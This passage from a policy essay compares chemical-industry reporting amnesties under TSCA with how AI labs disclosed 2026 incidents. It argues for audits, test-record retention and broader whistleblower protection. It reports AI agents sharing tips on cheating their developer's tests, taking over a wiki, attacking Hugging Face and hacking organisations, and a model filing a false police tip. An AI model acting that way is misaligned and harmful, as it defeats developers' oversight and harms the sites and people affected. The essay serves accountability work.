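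The Act also limits what companies can keep secret. Under the U.S. Code (2023), the usual protection for confidential business information doesn't stop the EPA from disclosing health and safety studies of a chemical that a company has offered for sale, must test, or must notify the agency about before making. This rule doesn't let the EPA reveal how a company makes a chemical or the proportions of a mixture. A similar rule for AI could let a regulator publish how well a monitor performed but not how the lab trained the model. The rule would have to cover more than models offered for sale, because otherwise a lab could keep its results secret by keeping the model in-house.

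By 1991 the EPA had found that some companies were failing to report worrying results because they had weighed them against other evidence and wrongly decided that they didn't matter. Companies complained that the agency had changed its interpretation of the law, and that its very high penalties discouraged them from searching their old files. The EPA denied changing its interpretation, but it offered a one-time deal.

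Companies that joined had to search their files for studies they should have reported. They would pay $15,000 for each late study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to $1 million in total. In return, the EPA would not penalize them further for reporting those studies late. A company official had to certify that the final report was "true, accurate, and complete", and the company would face ordinary penalties for any reportable study it left out. Companies also had to justify each claim of confidentiality and supply a version the public could read.

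The cap on penalties mattered most to companies with many studies to report. A company reached it with 67 human studies or 167 others, and paid nothing more for any beyond that. Without such a deal, the law now allows a penalty of up to $37,500 for each day a violation continues, or up to $13.7 million for one study reported a year late.

Companies handed over thousands of studies. They already had the results, so this is better evidence of hiding than of a failure to look. The EPA had published its guidance in 1978, which gave them years to comply, though some had probably misjudged what counted rather than deliberately concealed it. The only direct sign that penalties discouraged looking is the companies' own complaint, but it was about searching old files, and the people making it wanted lower penalties. Because an amnesty can only bring out studies that exist, we can't tell from this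 episode how many studies companies decided not to run.

The amnesty got results that the reporting duty had failed to get for more than a decade. The main danger is that companies may break the rules again and wait for another amnesty. The EPA tried to prevent this by making the offer only once, warning that it would pursue companies that didn't join, and counting each late study as a prior violation if the company broke the same rule again. The deal settled only the EPA's claims over late reporting, so it gave companies no protection from claims by people injured by a chemical.

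The EPA later used a similar deal to get one company to look for its own violations. EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results* describes a settlement in which Hewlett-Packard paid $112,750 for failing to notify the agency about a new chemical and agreed to audit its other facilities, with total penalties capped at $600,000. The audit found enough violations that the company paid the full $600,000 in 2001.

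The EPA may also require a manufacturer to produce information when the agency lacks enough to judge whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*. An AI regulator with this power could respond to an empty report by ordering a test.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic handled bad news

In 2026, OpenAI's agents took over DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They used it to swap tips on cheating in OpenAI's tests. Counts of their posts range from 15,000 to 20,000. The public learned of the episode from Reuters on 4 September. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

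It is unclear how long OpenAI had known about the activity, and its first statement gave no date. Reuters reported that the company's leaders had learned of it weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026), in a letter to Sam Altman, cited researchers who suggested that OpenAI knew by June and had taken steps to cut off the agents' access. If so, the company stayed silent for at least two months.

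After the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Greg Casar and Pat Ryan wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan says the company refused to answer. Casar's office noted in a follow-up letter that OpenAI's reply had acknowledged earlier activity in May in a footnote. Such a footnote might protect a company from an accusation of lying, but it doesn't tell readers what happened.

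OpenAI said it had treated the wiki as misalignment, meaning that a model had acted against its developers' intentions, rather than as a security incident. It added that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* finds some merit in this, because the wiki doesn't fit neatly into any of the EU code's incident categories. But the lack of a standard can't have been much of an obstacle, because OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports on other worrying behaviour, only 12 days after the Reuters story. It had also sent the European Commission a report on the wiki by 7 September, though the Commission wouldn't say when it received the report.

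Anthropic's case was much smaller. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". Anthropic said that Claude had been generating and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and that its instructions didn't rule out submitting forms.

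| | OpenAI's use of the wiki | Claude's police tip |
|---|---|---|
| Event | From May 2026, for roughly two months | 18 July 2026 |
| Lab's discovery | By June, according to researchers; weeks before 4 September, according to Reuters | 28 September |
| Authorities told | European Commission, by 7 September | Philadelphia police, 7 October |
| Public disclosure | 4 September, by Reuters | 9 October, by Anthropic |

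Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to tell the police. A deadline that starts when the lab discovers an incident would have made almost no difference. SB 53 allows 15 days, which Anthropic would have met if the law had covered the tip. Only a duty to check what its models were doing could have shortened the 72 days. In the wiki case, OpenAI already had information to report, so a deadline would have helped if the incident had clearly qualified.

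Anthropic published the tip before any journalist found it. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company said that this and similar cases had minimal real-world impact. It withheld the names of the organisations involved, both at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are reasonable grounds, but without the names outsiders can check little.

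Some evidence also suggests that disclosure makes labs search harder. After OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found that its models had hacked three organisations, as PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports. Anthropic published this on 30 July. The search missed an incident from January, which Anthropic found in August while assembling records for METR. A lab may search more carefully when it knows someone else will read the files.

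### Who could notice an omission

Two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, rather than OpenAI or an official auditor, found the wiki in late August by searching the open web for signs of unauthorised agents (Stan, 2026, *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*). Organisations that own the affected sites can also raise the alarm. On 5 October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited its wikis and burdened its servers with millions of requests. *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (Januschewsky, 2026) points out that this report came from Wikimedia, not OpenAI. However, outside researchers and site owners can find only what reaches the internet.

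An outside evaluator can see much more, but only where the lab lets it look. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack concentrated on 7 to 13 July. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) reports that earlier incidents and OpenAI's own response were outside the investigation's scope. METR published its findings on 26 August, nine days before Reuters revealed the wiki. It took no payment from OpenAI and did careful work, but an investigation concentrated on one week in July was unlikely to find something that started in May. Blumenthal's letter cites a New York Times report that OpenAI dictated the terms, and calls for mandatory independent audits.

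An auditor would compare a lab's records with what it reported. Random sampling would catch common omissions but probably miss rare ones. Suppose a lab has a log of 141,000 test runs, and 1,200 of them come from a monitor it never mentioned. An auditor who read 500 runs at random would have a nearly 99% chance of seeing at least one of the 1,200. If only three runs in the log contained a hacking incident, the same sample would have about a 1% chance of including any of them. To find rare incidents, the auditor would need a complete log and software to search all of it.

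Regulators can demand records that a lab would rather not share, if the law lets them. *TSCA §§11, 15, 16, and 17*, a guide to enforcing the Toxic Substances Control Act, explains that the EPA can inspect chemical companies and subpoena witnesses. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no such powers. Legal powers may not be enough, since in 2010 the EPA's inspector general called for the agency to choose its inspection targets more strategically. An AI regulator could start by comparing labs. If one lab reported several incidents and a similar lab reported none, the regulator would have good reason to ask how hard the second had looked for them.

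These checks would be more useful if a named executive had to sign a statement that the report listed every relevant test. An auditor who found one missing test could then prove the statement wrong. Without that statement, the lab could say it had never promised a full list.

### The limits of SB 53's whistleblower protection

A lab's own staff are the most likely to notice that a report leaves something out. OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so, but the employees' complaint was about executives.

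SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who raise concerns with the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also let those employees report anonymously within the company and send them monthly updates. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed which employees were eligible for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

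The final text covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who saw a hidden test result might not qualify, and neither would a contractor. By contrast, the Toxic Substances Control Act protects any employee who starts or helps with a proceeding under that law.

SB 53 also protects employees only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The German wiki probably doesn't meet that standard, and the police tip certainly doesn't. Nolan notes that no US law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki, so an employee would have struggled to show that not disclosing it was illegal. Because the protected channels don't include journalists, SB 53 wouldn't have protected the employees who spoke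 to Reuters. California's broader whistleblower law covers employees in general, but it mainly protects people who report lawbreaking.

A new disclosure duty would partly fix this. If SB 53 required labs to report incidents like the wiki, staff who revealed that a lab had hidden one would be reporting a violation. Legislators would still have to extend whistleblower protection to people outside the safety team.

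### Why a missing safety tool is harder to find

An evaluator with access to an internal model can test it for abilities the lab hasn't reported. Outsiders can also roughly guess its abilities from what rival models do or how fast earlier models improved. If a lab reported that its best internal model was no better at coding than one from a year ago, few people would believe it.

No test of a model can reveal a monitor that the lab built but never connected to it, because the model behaves exactly as it would if the monitor didn't exist. There is also no trend from which to predict how many safety tools a lab is likely to have.

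| Who might notice | An unreported capability | A shelved safety tool |
|---|---|---|
| The public | If the model acts outside the lab, or a rival shows what is possible | Almost never, without a leak |
| Outside evaluators | By testing the internal model | Only from records or interviews |
| Auditors | By comparing test results with the lab's report | By finding the tool's tests in a complete log |
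| Regulators | By comparing labs or ordering a test | By questioning staff, if the law allows |
| Staff | Many employees use the model | Perhaps only the team that built the tool |

If the few engineers who tested a monitor leave and the lab deletes the results, an auditor may find nothing. A rule requiring labs to keep test records would therefore matter more for safety tools than for capabilities, because an evaluator can retest a model but not a monitor that no longer exists.

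Interviews are probably the best way to find such tools. An evaluator could ask each safety team which tools it had built or tested in the past year, and why any had gone unused. Terms like Apollo's with OpenAI might keep the answers out of a public report, but a regulator could hear them in confidence and then ask the lab for the records.
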